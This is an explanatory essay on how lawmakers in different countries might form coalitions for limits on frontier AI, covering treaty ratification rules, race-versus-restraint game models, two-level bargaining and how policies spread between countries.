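# A global coalition of lawmakers for AI governance: how national campaigns could become an international movement

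## What can lawmakers do about a technology built in other countries?

A coalition of lawmakers is a group of legislators who act together on one issue, across parties or countries, through a shared statement, network or organisation. Campaigners in several countries are trying to build such coalitions around artificial intelligence by asking members of parliament and of Congress to support limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some want an international ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in most cognitive tasks. In September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *قانون بريطاني لمواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي لحقوق الإنسان*, more than 70 UK MPs and peers urged the prime minister to back such a ban and lead an international effort to stop the technology.

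Most of the companies that such a ban would bind are not British. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable AI models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones ("notable" is a wider category than "frontier"). Computing power is even more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPU clusters are the linked chips on which companies train large models), China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. A French deputy who votes to outlaw the training of superintelligence is therefore outlawing something that few companies in France, if any, could attempt. Taiwan's legislators have a hold on the industry that most others outside the two leading countries lack, because one Taiwanese company,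 TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

### The demands

A *ban* is a legal prohibition on developing a class of AI, usually superintelligence. A *pause* is a temporary halt to advanced AI development until stated conditions are met. *Red lines* are specific uses or behaviours that every country would prohibit while other AI development continues. Campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asking governments for a binding agreement. *Extreme risks from AI*, a webinar notice from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (the world body of national parliaments), lists four areas of concern that experts have identified: offensive cyber capabilities, help for non-experts in making biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

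Suppose a company is about to train a larger model than any before it. Red lines would let it go ahead, provided that the model does not, for example, coach an amateur through making a pathogen. A pause would make it wait. A ban on superintelligence would let it go ahead up to some point, which the law would have to define. That is difficult because nobody has built a superintelligence to measure against, and bills define the term differently. A legislator can consistently support one of these demands and vote against the other two. The EU already has red lines in its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned certain uses of AI, including some predictive policing and emotion recognition.

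Supporters of limits fear that developers will lose control of systems more capable than people, and that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, a sympathetic opinion article, quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. It also cites the call for a global slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026. These are insiders' judgements, and there is no accepted method for checking a figure like Hubinger's. Opponents answer that limits would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic gains, and would give the lead to whichever country ignored them. The US government has taken this side in executive orders, one of which, in December 2025, sought to curb state AI laws in the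 name of American "global AI dominance". Others doubt that superintelligence is near enough, or well enough defined, to legislate about, and would rather parliaments dealt with harms people already suffer. The research institute LawAI accepts that some safety rules reduce innovation, but argues that others would add a good deal of safety with little loss of innovation, and that governments should adopt those first.

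### A legislator's instruments

Legislation is lawmakers' strongest instrument, and they use it often. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150. The subjects ranged from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. An AI law doesn't have to restrict anyone, though. *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a UNESCO brief for parliamentarians, sorts the world's AI bills into nine approaches, from light-touch to demanding. Statutes of principle are at the light end, and a statute that contains only principles creates no specific duties and no penalty for ignoring those principles. Japan's act of May 2025 mainly promotes research, shared infrastructure and training. The EU's AI Act is much more demanding. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep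 logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

The European act also suggests how a parliament can reach a company abroad. Its rules apply to AI systems placed on the European market or used there, wherever the developer trained them, so an American firm that wants European customers has to comply. This works well for products but badly against a system that a company trains in Texas and never sells in Europe. Supporters of a ban worry most about that case because they think building the system is itself dangerous. Lawmakers also face an obstacle at home, because in many parliaments the government controls the timetable. In the UK, a private member's bill (one introduced by a legislator who is not a minister) rarely becomes law.

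Lawmakers can hold hearings and committee inquiries without a majority in the chamber. The number of AI-related witnesses before US congressional committees rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% to 37%, making the companies that lawmakers might regulate the largest group, while academics' share fell to 15%. A committee can invite executives from a company based in another country but has little power to make them attend.

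An inquiry can still produce a detailed proposal. On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a dedicated regulator. RTP's *Comissão parlamentar britânica defende nova legislação para controlar IA* reported that the committee wanted authorities to be able to assess models before companies release them, and the law to prohibit uses incompatible with human rights. The government has to reply to such a report but does not have to agree with it.

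Questioning ministers matters more here than on most domestic subjects, because only governments can negotiate with Washington or Beijing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the UK and the United States declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed. A British MP could ask the responsible minister why, on the record, and ask again when the policy changed. The IPU's case for parliaments includes their ability to hold governments to their summit promises.

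Public spending on AI is small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI put US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025. The UK, Europe's largest public spender by the same figures, committed about $1.6 billion in contracts over those twelve years. A legislature that refused all of this money would barely slow a frontier company. It can do more by funding things that companies do not supply, such as a regulator with enough engineers to test a model. Spending bills also carry other measures. In July 2025, the US Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from one such bill, so states kept their power to legislate.

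The last instrument, apart from treaties, is speaking publicly. Lawmakers can speak in a debate, write in a newspaper, or sign a campaign statement, which is a short text that a campaign asks them to endorse publicly. Any member can do this, including a newly elected one in opposition, but it binds nobody.

### Three ways of approving a treaty

An international ban or pause would probably take the form of a treaty. Governments negotiate treaties, but many can ratify one (formally accept it as binding) only if their legislature approves it or at least does not object. The rules vary widely by country.

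In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the process. The president submits the text, and the Foreign Relations Committee may report it to the full Senate or decline to act. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire at the end of a Congress, so it can remain in committee for years. If it reaches the floor, senators can amend the text by simple majority, then attach reservations and understandings to the resolution of ratification, on which they finally vote. If the Senate consents, the president can still choose not to ratify the treaty, as Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview for the U.S. Senate.

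In Britain, by contrast, the government can ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister lays the treaty before Parliament and waits 21 sitting days, counting only days on which both Houses sit. If neither House resolves against it in that time, the government may ratify it without a vote. If only the Lords object, the minister can override them with a written statement of reasons. If the Commons object, such a statement instead starts another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again, and this can repeat without limit. MPs can therefore block a treaty for as long as a majority keeps voting against it. They cannot amend it, and the act does not let them force a government to sign one. In exceptional cases a minister may bypass the procedure, but not once either House has voted against the treaty. Parliament had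 less power under the earlier convention, the Ponsonby Rule, because a resolution against a treaty had no legal effect. PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an opinion article, still calls the UK an international outlier.

The European Parliament must consent, in a yes-or-no vote, to most major international agreements before the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can conclude them for the EU. One recent example is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The EU signed the convention that September. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament consented to its conclusion by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial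 Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May.

The vote was lopsided partly because the convention requires little of Europe. It commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights and democratic principles. It applies to public authorities and those acting for them, and leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a global baseline, which the EU's own law already exceeds. It does not halt frontier development. Consent in one legislature has also not brought it into force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The United States, the UK and Canada had signed but not ratified. The convention needs five ratifications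 to enter into force, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so all three of those are still needed.

Governments can also choose a form of agreement that avoids these votes. The British procedure covers only agreements binding under international law, so it does not apply to a summit declaration. In the United States, presidents make executive agreements with other countries without submitting them to the Senate, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains. A limit on AI made this way would not need a two-thirds vote, but a later president could drop it more easily.

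### Three forms of coalition

Legislators can act with colleagues abroad in three main ways. All three can produce similar press releases about support from lawmakers in many countries, but they differ in who backs the announcement.

| Form | Who belongs | Who pays | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interparliamentary body | Parliaments, which send delegations | Mainly the member parliaments, out of public money | Resolutions and declarations, which do not bind its members; its own programme |
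| Membership network | Individual legislators, who join in their own name | Usually governments and foundations through grants, sometimes members through dues | Its own positions and projects |
| Campaign's list of signatories | Legislators who have signed one text | The campaign organisation and its donors | Nothing as a group; the organisation writes the text and plans what follows |

The IPU is the largest body of the first kind, with 183 national parliaments as members, according to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *CPA Parliamentary Academy*. Its size gives its resolutions some authority, but their wording is mild. The declaration of its 2025 conference on AI "urged" parliaments to assess their readiness, review their data laws and support public education, according to the IPU's (2025) summary. Regional bodies can be even more deferential. When the interparliamentary assembly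 of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN met in November 2026, the Philippine deputy speaker Ferdinand Hernandez called AI a "growing threat" that needed cooperation between countries. He also told reporters that the assembly's resolutions would be "patterned on what transpires in ASEAN", meaning what the governments had agreed (Daily Tribune, *Hernandez Urges ASEAN Collaboration to Tackle AI's Growing Threat*, 2026).

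A membership network such as Parliamentarians for Global Action has less standing, because its members speak for themselves and not for their parliaments, but it does not need wording that the governing majorities of rival countries can all accept. Its secretariat can also keep working on one subject between elections, which individual members seldom have the staff to do.

The list of signatories is the quickest to assemble and can carry the sharpest demand, since only those who agree with the text sign it. The British appeal for a ban on superintelligence is one example. Signatories don't have to meet, and a list drawn from several countries gives them no common procedure for changing the text or settling disagreements about what it requires. A signature also doesn't oblige a member to vote for any particular bill or treaty, so the campaign has to go back to the signatories in each parliament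 to ask for their votes.

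## Why would a limit on AI in one country depend on other countries?

Some campaigners seek signatures in several parliaments at once because they think no country can protect itself through its own laws alone. A company that faces a ban in one country could develop the same system in another. A rival country that kept developing AI might benefit from the ban. And if anyone built a dangerous system, the harm would reach the countries that had banned it.

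Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign organisation ControlAI, mostly argues that harm would cross borders. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), an opinion article for the British broadcaster LBC, he says that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every country, so if the United States banned it, the country and its allies would also have to prevent its development elsewhere. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, puts more weight on competition. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), he describes companies that each feel compelled to speed ahead because their competitors are.

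### The disputed premises

How much development would move abroad is uncertain and depends on which country acts. A company can move staff, money and finished models quickly, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre. Miotti, writing for Persuasion in June 2026, compares the power use of such centres to that of small cities. A company that left Britain would find plenty of computing power in the United States, but one that left the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's capacity, would find much less elsewhere. The European Union has only about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

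Whether a rival gains from another country's restraint is more contentious. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it does, using a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. If two countries both have a capability of 10 and ψ is 0.5, each has a security of 5. If one pauses at 10 while the other advances to 12, the first country's security falls to 4, even though its own capability hasn't changed. The paper concludes that competing countries will cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a future one. Supporters of a ban reject that distinction.

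The advocates differ somewhat on whether states have an interest in developing superintelligence. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former UK defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Miotti agrees. Hunt concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, but argues that they would risk losing control of their own military systems.

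A limit on AI in one country depends on other countries when the harm it targets can cross borders. Human extinction caused by superintelligence would affect every country, but people who doubt that superintelligence is close won't vote on that basis. Cyberattacks and engineered pathogens also cross borders, and they don't require superintelligence. Many other harms stay within the country where they occur. For example, a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces protects a country's own workers whatever its neighbours allow, so the case for international limits doesn't extend to AI law in general.

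### A two-country example

A small example shows why these disagreements matter. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such payoffs.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
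| A races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain. But a country that restrains alone gets nothing, so A has to consider the probability *p* that B will restrain. If A restrains, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4*p*. If A races, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A country that puts the chance at 60% will race (2.6 against 2.4), even though it would prefer that both restrain.

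If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is worth at least as much only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which means *p* ≥ 2, and no probability is greater than 1. A therefore races even if it is certain that B will restrain. B reasons in the same way, so both get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both restrained.

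Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 5 a prisoner's dilemma and the version with a payoff of 3 an assurance game or trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that each choose to race or pause, cites earlier work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that classifies the AI race as a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma before disputing it, and warns against putting much weight on the specific numbers in such tables. The threshold of 2/3 would change with slightly different payoffs, but the difference between the two games depends only on whether racing alone has a higher payoff than joint restraint.

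Some governments may not see a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Two players who always played safe could expect a total of 59 each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 68 each, reduced by the chance of losing everything to the risk they had accumulated. The totals are equal when that chance is about 13%. A government that thinks the risk is well below its own break-even point would rather see everyone race than everyone stop, and promises from its rivals will not change its mind. President Trump's description of superintelligence as "almost completely good", reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), suggests a belief of this sort.

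Miotti's view implies another table, in which racing by either country leaves both with nothing. Restraint is then worth 4*p* and racing 0, so A can't lose by restraining itself and doesn't need assurance about B. But A still has a strong reason to stop B from racing, which is why his proposals focus more on deterring other countries than on reassuring them.

### What a coalition could change

When racing alone is worth 3, each country is willing to restrain if it is confident enough that the other will too. Lawmakers can provide some of that confidence. If public support in B's parliament raises A's estimate of *p* from 60% to 70%, restraint becomes A's better choice. Allies could also reduce the disadvantage of restraining alone, for instance by sharing defensive technology. If their help were worth 1 to a country that restrained alone, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

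If racing alone has a payoff of 5, reassurance is not enough and the coalition has to change the payoffs. A penalty that lowered the racing country's payoff by 2 would bring it back to 3 and restore the threshold of 2/3. Miotti proposes penalties of this kind in Persuasion. Members of an agreement would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside who tried to build it. He points out that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that one American firm, Nvidia, dominates the design of those chips. For the penalties to work, the countries that agree to them must control something the racing country needs and be willing to accept their own losses from withholding it. A coalition of countries with few chips and small markets could threaten a leading power, but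 its penalties would probably lower that power's payoff by much less than 2.

A government can also make a *conditional commitment*, a promise to restrain itself if others do, which avoids the payoff of 0 from restraining alone. Such a promise also changes the other side's incentives. Suppose that B makes one and will certainly race if A does. A can then no longer get 5 by racing alone, so racing gives it only 2. If A restrains itself and believes that B will keep its promise with probability *q*, it can expect 4*q*. Restraint is therefore at least as good for A as racing when *q* is at least one half. *Against racing to AGI* describes the reverse effect, arguing that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

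This works only if B quickly notices that A has broken the agreement. If A could race in secret for long enough to win, its payoff would again be 5. Miotti thinks monitoring is feasible for now because anyone can track the construction of large data centres in satellite images, but he warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

A weakness of conditional commitments is that everyone can wait for everyone else. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hassabis could say this sincerely and never have to pause. A legislature could make a more definite commitment by passing a ban that takes effect on the day a named second country enacts an equivalent one. The ban would still need a test of equivalence, which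 each side would have a motive to read narrowly.

Some critics worry more about what would happen if an international ban worked. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of his argument, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. He thinks a ban meant to last until scientists have that proof would require an authorised institution to build it, under governments that already have armies and police. Miotti's version avoids such an institution, since he wants a group of strong countries with domestic bans and no global regulator, but it leaves open how the ban would end.

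### Negotiating abroad and at home

The example treats each country as if it had a single set of wishes. Robert Putnam dropped that assumption in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In his model, the *two-level game*, a head of government negotiates with foreign governments (Level I) and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs (Level II), including legislators, ministries, interest groups and sometimes the wider public. Putnam defines a country's *win-set* as all the agreements that would win approval at home. An agreement between two governments can last only if it lies in both win-sets.

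In another hypothetical example, an AI treaty's strictness is scored from 0 for no limits to 10 for a complete ban. A's legislature would approve anything from 3 to 7 and B's anything from 5 to 9, so the negotiators can settle between 5 and 7. If A's legislators then announce that they will reject anything stricter than 6, A gains, because B has to accept a treaty between 5 and 6 or go without one. If they reject anything above 4, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no treaty. A smaller win-set therefore helps a country bargain, unless it is so small that it prevents agreement. American negotiators used this advantage in the 1970s when they told Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept any new canal treaty.

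A campaign that persuades legislators in A to accept stricter limits makes agreement more likely, but A's negotiator can then no longer use the excuse that parliament would never approve them. This doesn't hurt campaigners who want strict limits. Their risk is that legislators in B who have promised their voters a complete ban will feel bound to reject anything below 10, and so defeat the treaty at 7 that both governments could have signed. Putnam noticed that rallying supporters behind a firm position can harden their attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify.

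Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Inside each government, a minority already wanted the measure that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Putnam concludes that these policies needed both foreign pressure and domestic supporters. Campaigners for AI limits hope legislators in several countries will similarly press their own governments to do their part of a shared bargain. At Bonn, though, each government offered the others something they wanted for their economies. Britain or Canada would have to find something comparable to offer a country that leads in AI.

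In Putnam's account, what lawmakers can achieve is also limited because the chief negotiator can refuse a deal that the legislature would accept. Putnam reads the evidence as showing that, after the First World War, perhaps 80% of the US Senate and public favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have tolerated. President Wilson rejected the reservations, and the treaty failed.

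### Promises that survive an election

A government may break an agreement because it expects to gain, which Putnam calls *voluntary defection*. It may also intend to keep the agreement but fail to get it approved at home, which is *involuntary defection*. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress declined to approve the change. Involuntary defection makes other governments warier of a country, and the US Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties makes it more likely to happen.

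Public commitments by lawmakers could reduce that worry. Putnam found that negotiators are often badly informed about politics on the other side, but they could check a list of named legislators who have promised to vote for a specific treaty. If 67 senators made that promise, foreign governments would have better grounds for confidence than a president's word. Commitments from several parties could also make a policy more durable, since some members of a new government would already have publicly supported it. Legislators can still change their minds, and an election may remove many of those who signed.

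Research on this question deals more with legislatures' formal role than with legislators' signatures. Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) uses American cases, including economic sanctions, to argue that legislatures make international commitments more credible, partly because they work in the open. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that American treaties outlast executive agreements, and attributes the difference to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent. According to Cambridge University Press's summary, the executive agreements in the comparison are congressional-executive agreements, which need ordinary majorities in both houses. The result therefore suggests that a harder vote is better than an easier one, but does not show what a legislature's approval adds to an agreement that had none. In a reply, Koremenos (2019) notes that Nyarko uses an agreement's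 lifespan as a proxy for its durability. An agreement can end because it has done its job, and presidents may choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to last. Signing a campaign statement demands far less of a legislator than a Senate vote, so it would be rash to assume that it has the same effect.

### Could one country do it alone?

A country that hosts the leading developers might not need other countries' cooperation to limit AI. If Congress banned the training of superintelligence, the law would cover most of the companies likely to attempt it and most of the computing power they use. The US government has already shown that it can act quickly. In 2026, according to Miotti's article in Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had to disable both. On this view, campaigners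 in London or Ottawa would do better to spend their money in Washington.

The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* (2026), a Hong Kong editorial, calls unilateral regulation "inherently insufficient" because no nation could survive an uncontrollable superintelligence. A permanent solution does require other countries, but the United States could delay superintelligence alone. An American ban would leave development to China, which has far fewer chips, and to companies elsewhere, which would need years to build replacement data centres. Nobody knows how long the delay would last, because a share of computing power doesn't translate directly into months of lead. A better reason why a national limit depends on other countries is that the leading country has the most to give up. Its legislators are therefore the most likely to believe that their country would gain by racing while others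 hold back, and to ask what their rivals will do. The United States could stop most frontier development alone, but it may be unwilling to do so without commitments from others.

The other objection is that a large market can export its rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed this idea, which she called the "Brussels effect". Companies that have to follow EU rules in Europe often apply them everywhere because that is cheaper than running several systems. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes multinational firms doing this with Europe's data protection law, under the threat of large fines. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the Council of the EU announced that the AI Act "can set a global standard" when it adopted the law in 2024. If that were so, European legislators could limit AI worldwide without other countries' agreement.

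Neither the AI Act nor the Brussels effect reaches a model that its developer never sells in Europe. The Brussels effect also depends on one standard being cheaper to meet than two. A developer that can switch off certain functions for European users, or release a model later in Europe, has little reason to change what it builds at home.

Exporting rules also provokes resistance. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems six days before they were due to apply. Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. While the proposal was pending, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that it did not go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminium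 tariffs would depend on more digital reforms, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* finds that the US pressure had support in member states and in the European Commission, so it is hard to say how much the threats achieved. Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, warned that postponement would weaken the EU's ability to shape AI rules elsewhere.

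European legislators could still use their large market to help a coalition by closing it to any company that trained a prohibited model anywhere, even if the company never offered that model to Europeans. This would punish the development itself, much like the penalty of 2 in the two-country example, and a company would lose more business with each country that joined the ban. It would also risk retaliation of the kind Lutnick threatened, which a group of countries could bear more easily than one.

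## How does a campaign in one country affect campaigns in others?

Closing a market puts economic pressure on a foreign government. A law, or even a bill, can also influence legislators abroad who face no such pressure, by giving them an example to follow or avoid. Both are forms of *policy diffusion*, in which one government's policy choice changes the likelihood that others make the same choice. In the introduction to a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) set out four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently, for domestic reasons. Anyone who claims that one country's AI campaign is helping another's needs a reason to reject that hypothesis.

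### Four mechanisms

Some of the clearest measurements of how policies spread come from tobacco laws. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tracks when, between 1975 and 2000, each of the 675 largest American cities restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. It measures each mechanism of diffusion separately and controls for city characteristics such as income and education, since similar cities might pass similar laws without influencing each other.

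*Learning* happens when evidence from elsewhere changes what policymakers believe about a policy. Shipan and Volden found that when the share of a state's population living under a local restriction rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city in the state would adopt it rose by 49%. They used that share to measure the opportunity to learn. They had no city-level data on whether the laws worked, and relied on health research that found they generally did.

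If countries learned from each other's AI policies, they would adopt a policy after seeing its results elsewhere. For example, if one country required tests before a model's release and the tests caught dangerous models at modest cost, countries that studied the outcome might copy the rule. They would learn less from a ban on superintelligence, because if the ban worked, no disaster would happen, and people who never believed in the danger would expect that anyway. Legislators could still learn whether the ban's supporters kept their seats and whether companies left. They might also learn selectively. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Lee and Strang on rich countries that cut public-sector jobs in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

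*Emulation*, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means copying a government because of who it is, regardless of what its policy achieved. A city whose nearest larger neighbour had a restriction was three times as likely to adopt one. But much of this effect was learning. With all four mechanisms in the same model, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, and the effect was weaker still two years after the neighbour acted. Countries would probably emulate an AI law quickly, before its results were known, and would copy prestigious or culturally close countries. Emulation might also produce laws that do little, such as a licensing scheme for frontier training runs in a country where no company could afford such a run. Strang and Chang, cited by Simmons and colleagues, found that many countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending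 only in developed countries.

*Competition* works through fear of losing business. Cities were less likely to restrict smoking when neighbours within ten miles had no such law, presumably because diners could go there instead. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to such neighbours cut the odds of adoption by a third. Competition can therefore delay a restriction at first, then help it spread once neighbours have adopted it. To detect this effect in AI policy, a researcher would need to identify which countries compete for the same data centres and AI companies, then check whether each responds more to its competitors than to other countries.

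*Coercion* means that a powerful government changes a weaker one's incentives. Simmons and colleagues say that a researcher must identify the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy, and trace the channel of influence. The American tariff threat over the EU's digital rules meets these requirements, though that alone doesn't prove that the threat changed the EU's decision.

Coercion can also stop a policy from spreading. Where a state law overrode local smoking rules, the odds of a city adopting such a rule fell by 94%, and the tobacco industry sought these state laws for that purpose. The ban on state AI regulation that the US Senate rejected would have worked the same way.

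### Similar bills, common causes

Similar laws in two countries don't prove that one country influenced the other. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes such influence, called diffusion, from convergence, in which policies become more alike for any reason. The British and American AI bills both appeared in September 2026, which leaves at least two possible explanations besides diffusion.

Similar bills can appear in two countries without either country influencing the other. One possible explanation is a common author, such as a campaign organisation that gives the same draft to sympathetic members of both parliaments. Identical clauses would then reveal the shared source, but neither country influenced the other if each bill would have appeared anyway. Another is a common event. A widely reported AI accident, or a warning like the one Dario Amodei gave that September, reaches legislators in many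 countries at once, and some of them will respond with bills. Social scientists call this general difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who asked in the 1880s whether societies with similar customs had developed them separately or copied them.

The order of events helps a little in showing whether one country's campaign influenced another's, and drafting records help more. The most useful comparison would be between countries that received the same news and the same campaign but differed in what they knew about a foreign vote. For example, if campaigners gave a draft bill to Canadian and Australian members in spring, and only the Canadians heard that it had passed a stage in London and then introduced it, the British vote probably mattered. Sponsors' statements are weaker evidence, since they may cite a foreign precedent to support a bill they had already decided to introduce.

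The definition of diffusion that Simmons and colleagues use allows for go-betweens. When a campaign persuades a second country to copy a law passed in the first, that counts as diffusion if the second legislature would have acted differently had the first voted no.

### How campaigners bring in foreign help

In research on movements, the best-known account of how people carry demands across borders is the boomerang pattern, from Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). As *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, a local group fails to persuade its own government and asks international organisations for help. These organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on the government that blocked the group.

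An American group that failed to persuade Congress could try this by asking British or Japanese legislators to raise AI limits with Washington. But the pattern depends on the outside governments having some leverage over the target, which here would be the most powerful country in AI. It fits better where the blocked campaign is in a smaller state that cares what its allies think.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the opposite route, in which international organisations that are blocked at the international level start a campaign themselves and take it into particular countries. For example, an organisation that wants a treaty on superintelligence but finds no government willing to negotiate one might start recruiting members of national parliaments. The route affects how lawmakers see a campaign, because people tend to assume that a boomerang campaign speaks for the local group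 that asked for help, whereas a campaign that arrives from abroad has to show that it has local support.

Sidney Tarrow's *The New Transnational Activism* (2005) explains how local protest becomes transnational without an appeal for outside pressure. Tarrow distinguishes diffusion, in which activists in one place copy what others did elsewhere, from scale shift, in which they begin to coordinate at a higher level, with broader claims and a new target. Scale shift requires someone to connect groups that had no previous contact, turn local grievances into a more general argument, and organise joint action. It would be diffusion if Canadian campaigners translated a British statement into French and collected signatures in Ottawa. It would be scale shift if the British and Canadian groups agreed on a common demand and took it together to, say, a summit of heads of government. Tarrow also stresses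 that most of these activists stay rooted in their own countries' politics, as they must to have any influence at home.

### Tipping points

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) offers the most optimistic account for a campaign that few countries support. It divides the life of a norm, defined as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, into three stages. First, committed advocates persuade some states to adopt the norm. If enough do, other states follow in a *norm cascade*, because of pressure to conform, a desire for legitimacy, or their leaders' desire for self-esteem. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

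Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. They conclude that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. A third of the United Nations' 193 current members would be about 64 countries.

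The figure is a rough pattern from past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody can predict exactly how many states a norm needs to reach a tipping point. Many norms never reach one. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many organisers with the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery. Finnemore and Sikkink also found that before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. If AI limits follow the same course, foreign examples will do little to help a campaign in the early stages, and each country will need its own movement.

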